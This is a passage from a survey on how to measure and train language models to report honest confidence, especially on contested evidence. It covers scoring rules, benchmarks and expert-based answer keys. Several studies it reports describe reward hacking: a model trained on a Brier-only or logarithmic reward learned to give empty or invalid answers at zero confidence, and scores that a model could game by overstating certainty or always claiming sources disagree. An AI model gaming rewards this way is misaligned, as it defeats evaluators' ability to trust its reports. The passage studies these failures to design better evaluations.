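A model's stated probability is one of several ways to estimate its confidence. Matta and colleagues compared three, using the open reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which they had answer each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times. For the first, they asked the model after each answer for the probability that it was correct. For the second, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". For the third, they calculated the share of the 16 answers that agreed with the one being assessed, without asking the model to judge it.

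| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model states | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of the word "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

This calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the plain averages elsewhere in this section. Even so, 0.778 is very poor. The model was close to certain about nearly everything, on a test where it was usually wrong. Its stated confidence in the different answers it gave to a single question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average.

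Müller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 685,000 long answers that open models from several developers gave to science and mathematics questions. Agreement among repeated answers was the most reliable guide to correctness, and stated confidence was generally a poor one. On hard questions, though, the stated confidence of some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family, tracked correctness better. Poor self-reports may therefore result from how developers train models, and newer models could well do better.

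Matta and colleagues also tested whether the confidence figures were consistent with each other, using two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?" An easier version supplies the first step by naming the director. Anyone who gets the full question right must also know the answer to the easier one, so Matta and colleagues argue that confidence should never be higher on the full question. When measured by the repeated-answer method, it was higher in 31% of cases. For the five other models with results, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%. Stated confidence was higher on the full question in only 4.9% of cases, mainly because the model stated nearly 100% for both versions.

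The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate, so some reversals will be noise. Matta and colleagues also note that agreement among answers may not be the same as credence. Naming the director can also give the model new information. If it had high confidence in the wrong director and in that person's birthplace, it could reasonably become less confident when given the right name. Even so, rewording a question can change these figures, which matters to anyone who uses them to decide when to consult an expert. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased questions, the repeated-answer figure moved by 0.16 on average.

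### A score that counts "I don't know"

Burns (2025) argues in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that evaluators should look at both how much probability a model puts on the correct answer and where it puts the rest.

| | A | B | C (correct) | D | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.188 |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | +0.116 |

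Both models give the correct answer 40%, so a Brier score for the claim "C is correct" would be the same for both. Model 1 puts nearly all the rest on wrong answers, whereas Model 2 puts most of it on "I don't know". Burns's Distributional Correctness Score separates them. In its default form it is

(probability on the correct answer − total probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

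Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61. The score ranges from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0.

Burns applied the score to six fairly small models on 12 existing benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The same model answered 68% of the MMLU questions correctly.

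This is informative as a description of how a model spreads its probability, but it is seriously flawed as an incentive because it does not reward honest probabilities. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no effect", and a model's credence in "yes" is 60%. If it reports 60% and 40%, it earns 0.2 when "yes" is right and −0.2 when "yes" is wrong, for an average of 0.04. If it claims to be certain of "yes", it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. With more options too, a model does best to put everything on its best answer when it is more than 50% sure of it, and otherwise on "I don't know", as it would under a penalty of one mark per error.

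Burns accepts this and calls the score "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". He argues that benchmark questions have definite answers, so it makes little sense to ask how often each option is correct. He wants models to abstain instead of being confidently wrong. But a proper scoring rule doesn't require the outcome to be random. As Damani and colleagues observe, a model's answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, but a model with limited information can still be uncertain which. A stated credence of 60% describes that uncertainty. A score that rewards models for rounding 60% up to 100% is a poor choice for contested evidence, where the size of the credence is much of what a reader wants to know.

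### Training models on a proper score

The choice of rule matters more once developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had the model state its confidence p after each answer and added a Brier term to the reward:

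o − (p − o)²

A right answer scores 1 point at 100% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer loses 1 point at 100% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

The reward needs its first term, o, because with the Brier term alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues used only the Brier term, the model learned to produce empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

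When the reward includes both terms, the trick no longer works. A model with probability q of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating p = q. That expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The same approach can fail with the logarithmic score. A model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so has an expected reward of about −0.07, but it would get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

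Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward, it made real predictions, 34% of them right, and had a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic reward did not fall back on invalid answers and performed only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier reward.

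Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
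|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration on unfamiliar questions got worse. Adding the Brier term improved both measures with little loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics gave a similar result: calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the Brier term.

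Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to do this before stating a probability, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

They also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. This reduced calibration error only to 0.31, probably because it trains a model to judge whether its confidence is above 50% but not how far above. The comparison is slightly unfair, since they had to prevent this model from abstaining to measure its confidence.

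*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's own account of the method, is a little too optimistic. It says the method cuts calibration error by "up to 90 percent" with no loss of accuracy, but the 90% applies to HotpotQA, the task the model trained on. On unfamiliar questions, the error was about half that of the ordinarily trained model but still large, at 0.21. There, the model also still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

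The loss in accuracy depends on the model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with the MIT reward and compared the results with those of ordinary training. Calibration improved for all three, but accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and by only 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B. Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, so they had some interest in finding a loss. Their method recovered most of the lost accuracy in the first two models.

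### What a model learns when it learns its own accuracy

Better scores after training do not show what the model uses to estimate its confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this with ten small open models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would put on the correct option. The training penalised squared error, as the Brier score does, and did not use reinforcement learning. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

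Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because Yax and colleagues read the later predictions from the models' internal activity rather than their words.

On questions close to the training data, the trained models' predictions followed their true accuracy. On more distant questions, the predictions followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was right. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on unfamiliar medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

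Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy, because the answer a competent model repeatedly gives is usually right. It fails when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. Qwen3.5-9B did this on many of the four-option medical questions, so its true accuracy on them was close to zero, yet it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since it can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. They tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models might do better.

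Models that handle images show a similar limit. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes three such models trained to predict their own accuracy. They learned how accurate they were overall. But they were no better at predicting which kinds of question they often got wrong after training on their own results than after training on another model's.

In the migraine question, if most of a model's training text about the supplement repeats the two favourable trials, the model will probably answer "yes" every time, and that consistency will look like good grounds for confidence. Training on other topics might not correct this. The model would need training on similar questions, with feedback on whether its answers were right.

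### The missing outcome

Every formula in this section needs that feedback, because a score can't be computed without an outcome. Brier's forecasters could check the weather the next day. SimpleQA and HotpotQA have answer keys, and HotpotQA's covers even the questions from which Damani and colleagues removed all the evidence. C's 60% would earn 0.84 if the supplement works and 0.64 if it doesn't, but nobody can yet say which score to award. Setting the outcome to 0.5 wouldn't solve the problem, because the best reply would then be 50% whatever the trials had found, and D's noncommittal answer would score higher than C's estimate.

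## What can an answer be scored against when experts disagree?

To score C's reply today, an evaluator has to compare it with something other than the truth. There are several candidates, and each would give a different answer key for the migraine question. The expert panel in this table is invented, as are the trials.

| Target | What the evaluator might store |
|---|---|
| A review's verdict | "Uncertain effect" |
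| The share of experts holding each view | 70% of a panel say "yes" |
| The later resolution of the question | Nothing yet, then "yes" or "no" once a decisive trial reports |
| A formal grade of the evidence | "Low certainty" |
| Coverage of the main positions | "It works, as two small trials found" and "It has no effect, as a larger trial found" |
| A rubric written by experts | A list of points that a good reply makes |

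### A review's verdict

If the answer key is a review's verdict, "uncertain effect" can be the right answer. In MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues give each model the studies behind a Cochrane review, and a program checks whether the model's label exactly matches the reviewers' conclusion. Marking takes little work, and a model that picks a side where the reviewers couldn't gets no credit.

The label omits most of what C wrote, so C gets no credit for its 60% or its account of the trials. Polzak and colleagues also record how certain the reviewers were, where the review reports it, but this doesn't affect the mark. A benefit supported by weak evidence can therefore have the same answer key as one supported by strong evidence.

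The reviewers may also have had more evidence than the model. Polzak and colleagues kept a question if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers. The rest of the weight could come from data the model never sees, so the model might read its material correctly and still reach a different conclusion from the reviewers.

Verdicts go out of date, too. The reviews in MedEvidence appeared between 2014 and 2024, and a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average. If a fourth migraine trial came out tomorrow and changed the verdict, the answer key could stay wrong for more than a year.

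### The share of experts

An evaluator could instead poll experts and compare the model's probability with the split. Suppose seven of ten neurologists say that the supplement reduces migraine and three say that it doesn't. Count each "yes" as an outcome of 1 and each "no" as 0, and average the Brier loss, the squared distance between probability and outcome, over the panel. A model that states p has an average loss of

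0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

If 70% of an expert panel accepts a claim and 30% rejects it, a model that gives the claim probability p can be scored by the squared difference between p and each expert's verdict, counted as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The average penalty is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The 0.21 stays the same whatever p is, because no single number can match both camps. The first term is zero at p = 0.7, so a model whose credence is 0.4 is penalized 0.30 if it reports 0.4 and only 0.21 if it repeats the panel's 0.7.

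The rule is still proper, but for a different claim. It rewards an honest probability that a randomly chosen panel member says "yes", which is a fact about neurologists. Scoring against the truth could reverse the ranking. If 0.4 is the right credence for the supplement, the expected losses are as follows:

| Stated probability | Loss against the panel | Expected loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
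| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.33 |

A model that departs from the experts will often be wrong, so there is some reason to penalize it. But a departure can be justified. The seven neurologists may have formed their view before the larger trial came out, or they may all be relying on the same two small trials, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than seven independent judgments. The panel score gives a well-founded 40% the same mark as a careless 40%.

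A vote also omits how sure each expert is. If all ten neurologists were 60% confident that the supplement works, all ten would vote "yes" and the target would be 100%. A model that shared their view and stated 60% would lose 0.16, while one that stated 100% would lose nothing.

The remedy is to ask two questions. The first is what share of neurologists would say "yes", which the evaluator can score once the poll is in. This is a good way to check a report that experts are divided, since that is a claim about experts. The second is how likely the supplement is to work. Scoring that answer requires knowing whether the supplement works, which no poll can establish.

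Even for the question about experts, the panel has to be large enough to show how opinion is split. If a whole profession splits 70–30, two randomly chosen members will agree with each other 58% of the time, and the evaluator will see a consensus that doesn't exist. A panel of ten will reproduce the split exactly only about 27% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas want medical benchmarks to keep every physician's label so that evaluators can distinguish a wrong answer from one that sides with a minority of physicians. In the HealthBench data they analysed, however, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so the share of graders giving a particular label in those cases could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

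### Waiting for the answer

To reward a model for reporting its real credence in a claim, the evaluator has to score the reported probability against whether the claim is true. One way is to record the probability now and calculate its Brier score when the results of a decisive trial come out. The model then can't improve its expected score by reporting an expert panel's probability instead of its own.

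The evaluator must write down beforehand what will count as a resolution. "The supplement works" is too vague, because people could disagree about the new trial as much as they did about the old ones. "A trial with at least 2,000 patients finds at least one fewer migraine day a month" leaves less to argue about, although it narrows the question.

Waiting for a large trial can also take years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Some questions never get an answer, and those that do may not be typical, since funders have more reason to pay for large trials of promising treatments.

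A single resolved question also provides little evidence about which stated probability is better. In the example above, stating 40% beats stating 70% by an average of 0.09 per question. An evaluator would need about 43 independent questions like this one for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

Evaluators could save time by using disputes that have already ended. They would give the model only the early trials and score its stated probability against the later result. But if the later result was in its training data, the model may reproduce that result instead of basing its probability on the early trials. Using only results published after the model's training would avoid this, but there will be fewer of them.

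### A grade of the evidence

An evaluator who can't wait for the truth can still assess how good the current evidence is. Medicine has a standard method for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the grade for problems such as a high risk of bias or conflicting results, and can raise it if observational studies show a very large effect. The migraine trials might start at high, lose one level because they conflict and another because the estimate is imprecise, and end at low.

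A grade always refers to a particular claim about the size of an effect. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues recount in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* that the GRADE working group defined certainty in 2017 as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. The same migraine trials could therefore give low certainty that the supplement has any benefit and high certainty that it doesn't halve the number of attacks. If the evaluator's question leaves out the threshold, a model could give a correct grade for a different claim and be marked wrong.

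This target rewards a model for recognising weak evidence, which a benchmark whose correct answer is "yes" doesn't do. Partial credit is also easy to assign, since "moderate" is closer to "low" than "high" is. But "low certainty" can describe both a treatment that probably works and one that probably doesn't, so a model could get full marks without indicating which is more likely.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates agreement separately from evidence. Under its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), a team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The team then uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on five levels from "very low" to "very high".

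| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | | | Highest confidence |
| Medium agreement | | | |
| Low agreement | Lowest confidence | | |

Confidence rises towards the top right of this grid, but the guidance leaves room for judgment about the cells in between. Two teams could reasonably choose different confidence levels for the same combination of evidence and agreement, and an exact-match grader would mark one of them wrong.

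Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. Probabilities have a separate likelihood scale, on which "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, and authors must not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. If an evaluator read answer D's "hard to say" as 50%, the answer would break this rule. When the evidence for a finding is overwhelming, authors may state it as fact without expressing doubt.

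*ClimateX* (2023) tests models on sentences from the IPCC's sixth round of reports. Each sentence is labelled with the confidence level its expert authors assigned, and the model has to identify that level. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses the same labels and observes that the final reports largely leave out statements with "very low" confidence.

Under the guidance, authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that and assign no confidence level. The migraine claim might well fall into this category. A dataset built from confidence labels will therefore contain many well-supported findings and few of the most disputed ones, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in contested evidence.

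The experts' grade can also be systematically wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. This is good advice for any expert panel, including one whose votes will serve as an answer key.

### Covering the main positions

Some evaluators check whether a reply describes the competing answers. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers that represent different perspectives. It scores a reply on how fully it covers those perspectives and on whether it acknowledges that the question is debatable. C would do well on both measures, and A on neither.

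Keeping the measures separate is useful because a model can say "experts disagree" without knowing what they disagree about. D comes close to doing this, and it would score poorly on coverage because it mentions no position.

But scoring coverage alone doesn't reward a model for saying which position has better support. A reply could cover everything on the list by stating that some trials found a benefit and another found none, without mentioning that the last trial was larger. The score also depends on who wrote the list. If the list includes a view that almost no expert holds, a model loses marks for leaving it out. On a settled question, scoring coverage would reward false balance, so an evaluator who uses it needs separate evidence that the question is contested, such as a review or a poll.

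### A rubric written by experts

A rubric can combine several of these targets. For the migraine question, experts might give one point for reporting that the trials conflict, one for mentioning that the largest trial found no effect, one for giving a probability within a reasonable range, and one for not treating "uncertain effect" as "no effect". C would get at least three of the four points, B would get a point for its probability, and D would get at most the last point.

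A rubric is limited to what its writers thought of. They must also agree on how to describe the evidence, which may be what the experts dispute. Graders may then disagree about whether a reply meets the rubric.

HealthBench provides unusually good data on this last problem. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each judgment, a physician decided whether one reply in a medical conversation met one criterion. Differences in how strict or lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the specific combination of conversation, reply and criterion, and includes variation due to chance.

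Those percentages describe variation in the marks. When Borgohain and Mariathas instead analysed variation in how often the physicians disagreed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. So replacing a few badly written criteria, or a few unusually harsh physicians, would not have removed much of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

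It was also hard to predict which cases would divide the physicians. A statistical model using features such as reply length and the criterion's wording had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Another model, which used a numerical representation of the full text, did no better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't easily filter out these cases in advance.

The type of uncertainty in the conversation did make a difference. Separately from the marking, physicians had labelled each conversation by whether it contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

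| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The first two rates are almost the same, which is encouraging for using rubrics on contested evidence. Of the seven groups of criteria in HealthBench, "hedging" had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%.

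An evaluator can reduce disagreement caused by missing context by writing fuller questions, which for the migraine example might mean giving the dose, the type of patient and the outcome that matters. The benefit would probably be modest, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because a physician would mark the same case differently a second time. No physician in the data marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

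### Can a score reward a range?

C might prefer to say that the probability is between 30% and 70% rather than give a single number. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) explains its appeal with two coins. You know that one is fair, but you know only that the other's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Everyone accepts 50% for the fair coin. But the philosopher Jim Joyce argues that 50% is wrong for the mystery coin, because you would be treating the other possible chances as if you had reason to rule them out. He thinks you should adopt the whole range.

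If a range is sometimes the honest answer, evaluators will want a score that rewards it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) show in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* why this is difficult. A natural approach is to judge a range by its more favourable end, so that a range from a to b has a loss of (1 − b)² if the claim is true and a² if it is false. But then "0–100%" always has zero loss. The evaluator could add a penalty for width, k(b − a) for some constant k, but this creates a new problem.

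| Range stated | Loss with no charge | Loss with k = 0.3 | Loss with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% exactly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40–60% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 30–70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 20–80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0–100% | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

All of these ranges are centred on 50%, so each loses the same amount whether the claim is true or false. The best of these ranges to state therefore depends on k, which the evaluator chooses, and not on the model's real range. With no penalty for width, every model should state 0–100%. With k = 1, every model should state 50%. With k = 0.3, every model should state 30–70%, even if its real range is 20–80% or 40–60%.

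Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, single-number score can be strictly proper for probability ranges, meaning that no such score can always make the honest range the uniquely best report.

Schoenfield's proof of a related result assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a range earns an accuracy of r if the coin lands heads. As a single credence in heads moves from 0% to 100%, its accuracy if the coin lands heads moves continuously from 0 to 1, so some single credence also earns exactly r. Since this credence and the range tie on heads, nobody would have a reason to adopt whichever was less accurate on tails. Defenders of ranges can't accept that, because they hold that any coherent belief could be the right response to some body of evidence. The two must therefore also tie on tails.

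So for any range there is a single number that is exactly as accurate, however the coin lands. Schoenfield concludes that a concern for accuracy can't require anyone to hold a range, which leaves open whether something else could. Schoenfield also considers the reply that the accuracy of a range shouldn't be a single number. Even then, if we also assume that heads and tails count equally, 50% is never less accurate than a range centred on it.

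In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler look for an assumption to give up. Allowing the score to jump in a few places doesn't help, because it would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. They propose dropping the requirement that people regard their own credence as the only rational one, and argue that it is enough for people to regard it as one of the rational ones. Scores that meet this weaker condition exist, but every plausible one amounts to scoring a single number from the range, such as its midpoint. If the midpoint is scored, "50%" and "0–100%" would get the same score, and a model would have no incentive to say which it meant.

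One way around the theorem, used by Seidenfeld and colleagues, is to score the two ends of the range with separate losses that are never added together. The loss for the lower end includes an extra point whenever the claim is false, so any report's expected loss is highest at the lowest probability in the range. A cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected loss, therefore does best by reporting that probability. The loss for the upper end works the same way in reverse. If the two losses were added, a forecaster who knew nothing would lose 2 points by honestly stating 0–100%, but only 1.5 by stating 50%. A benchmark that used this method would have to rank models by their loss for one end of the range first and use the other only to break ties.

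A more recent solution involves the person who will use the forecast. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue that earlier work failed because a forecaster with a range of probabilities has no way to choose between reports that look better under different probabilities in that range. In their scheme, the user says how likely they are to apply each of several rules for combining the probabilities, such as taking the average or preparing for the worst case. One rule is then drawn at random, and the score depends on it. If the forecaster knew that the user would take the average, any range with the right average would score as well as the honest one. Randomising the rule makes the whole range matter, and Singh and colleagues prove that reporting the range honestly can then be the forecaster's best strategy. An evaluator would have to explain the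 scheme to the model and would still need to know whether the claim was true.

Philosophers have also questioned how to measure the accuracy of ranges. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out that there are several accuracy measures and several decision rules for people who hold ranges, and that only some combinations recommend having a range at all. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that the standard approaches make it rational to switch between a number and a range without new evidence. On their alternative, arbitrarily widening a number into a range is always irrational, while narrowing a range to a number can be fine. That seems a sensible rule for language models too. A model that widens 60% to "30–70%" should have learned something that justifies the change, but one that holds a range can reasonably pick a number when a user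 asks for one.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's most useful point for an evaluator is that the width of a probability range reflects the quality of the evidence, so an accuracy score is the wrong way to assess it. The evaluator can ask for a single probability and score it when the question is resolved. The evaluator can also ask separately how strong the evidence is and score that answer now against a grade such as GRADE's. C's reply contains material for both scores, since it gives a 60% probability and reports that the trials conflict.

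## How do language models answer when the evidence is contested?

A model that answers the migraine question with a flat "yes" could be making one of several mistakes. Its training data may not have included the larger trial, it may have learned about that trial but left it out of the answer, or it may have used all three trials and given the two small ones too much weight. Each mistake needs a different fix, but the reply looks the same. Benchmark designers can identify the cause only if they control what information the model has and what they ask it to report.

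### Acknowledging a dispute

The easiest test is whether a model mentions a dispute at all. DebateQA scores this separately from how well a reply covers the competing perspectives. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found them generally good at acknowledging a debate but uneven in their coverage. They also report that both measures agree with human preferences. They posted the preprint in August 2024, so the results are old by now.

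The gap is unsurprising, since anyone can guess that people disagree about whether schools should ban homework, even if they know none of the arguments.

Disputed facts are harder to recognise, because a question about a date or a border looks like any other factual question. Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on their 1,139 disputed Wikidata claims, where a good reply acknowledges the dispute, and none did so reliably. The two benchmarks tested different models, so the comparison is loose. The migraine question looks more like a Wikidata claim than a debate about homework, because "Does this supplement reduce migraine?" sounds as if it has an answer.

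Popular chatbots also leave out qualifications. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They assessed factuality, transparency (which includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

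Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. These questions aren't contested, because each nation's rule is a matter of record. A vague "rules may vary" would be an improvement, but the best reply would give each nation's rule.

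Full Fact repeated its questions daily, which can also reveal doubt that no single reply expresses. A user who asks only once can't tell that a chatbot would give a different answer, just as confidently, the next day. The charity found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. But some answers should change over ten weeks because the facts have changed, so an evaluator has to check each change against the news before calling it an inconsistency. The test used only 22 questions, so its results are more useful for identifying faults than for estimating how common they are.

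### Remembering both accounts

When a model doesn't mention a dispute, it may not have learned about it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with a benchmark called ElephantBench. They started from web pages that standard quality filters remove from training data, because models are less likely to have seen the facts on those pages many times. One language model looked for pairs of pages that gave incompatible values for the same fact, such as two birth dates for Mother Teresa, and another wrote questions about them. A third searched the web for independent support for each value, and human reviewers checked the rest. Of 8,254 candidate questions, 1,094 remained. They cover only 402 separate disagreements, because many are rewordings of one another.

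The 32 models had to answer from memory, without sources or search tools, but the instructions helped by telling them to state every value and note the disagreement if they recalled that reputable sources report different values. A model that knew one value was to give only that one, and a model that knew none was to say so. Some of the questions also hint at a conflict by asking what "various accounts" report.

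A reply counts as complete if it covers every stored value and as partial if it covers only some. It fails if it covers none or endorses a wrong value, so an honest "I don't know" counts as a failure.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
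| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The top three models would each score more than 97% on a benchmark that accepted either value, but on nearly half the questions they gave only one side of the disagreement.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the questions, graded the replies and was also one of the models tested. It ranked fifth, so bias toward its own replies is less of a concern. Three graduate students also graded replies from four of the models. They agreed with GPT-5.6-Sol's grades in 90% to 93% of cases, and their grades put the four models in the same order.

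To find out why models miss an account, Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a public training corpus that supported each value. They then estimated how the results changed with support for one value, holding support for the other constant. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the more common value was associated with 10 percentage points fewer failed replies but 14 points more partial ones. The same increase for the rarer value was associated with 15 points more complete replies and 15 points fewer partial ones. These are only associations, since most developers don't disclose their training data and the public corpus is a stand-in for it.

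If the pattern holds for medical evidence, getting a model to mention the larger migraine trial would take more text about that trial, not more web pages about the two favourable ones.

Scientific disputes may be easier for models to recall than most of the disagreements in ElephantBench, however, because a review that describes two conflicting trials in one paragraph gives a model a much better chance of learning about both. Across the benchmark, complete replies averaged 39% when the conflict came from different ways of measuring or estimating something, and 18% when sources reported different things. On one question about the worldwide death toll of the 1918 flu, 30 of the 32 models gave both estimates recorded in the benchmark, but no model gave both of the years that sources report for the founding of Grameen Bank. Writers on the 1918 flu often discuss how uncertain the death toll is,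 whereas a page with an unusual founding year probably doesn't mention that other pages give a different one.

### When the stored accounts are not equally good

ElephantBench rewards a model for recalling what sources report, whether or not the reports are reliable. One answer key gives both 78 and 80 as the number of votes for a New Zealand marriage bill, although one figure corrects the other. A model that gave only the corrected figure would get only partial credit, though most people would prefer its answer.

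A more serious problem is that some answer keys in the question set published with *Blind Men and the Elephant* create false balance. Some questions ask where Barack Obama was born, and their keys pair Honolulu with Mombasa, or the United States with Kenya, even though his birthplace is settled and the Kenyan claim is a conspiracy theory. A model that answers only "Honolulu" gets partial credit, while one that reports a conflict between the two cities gets full marks. The preferred answer stored with one of these questions begins by stating that reports conflict.

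Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a value with authoritative support may still reflect an error or misinformation. They present the benchmark as a test of memory, and it is a reasonable one, but its "complete" replies should not serve as a standard for good answers. Training a model on these answer keys would teach it to give equal space to a claim and its refutation.

Another gap in the grading instructions is that the judge must not penalise a reply for adding further variants if it attributes them to sources to explain the uncertainty. A model trained to maximise this score could learn to list several neighbouring dates and attribute all of them to "some accounts". Every question in the set has at least two stored values, so the score would not detect a model that always claims sources disagree.

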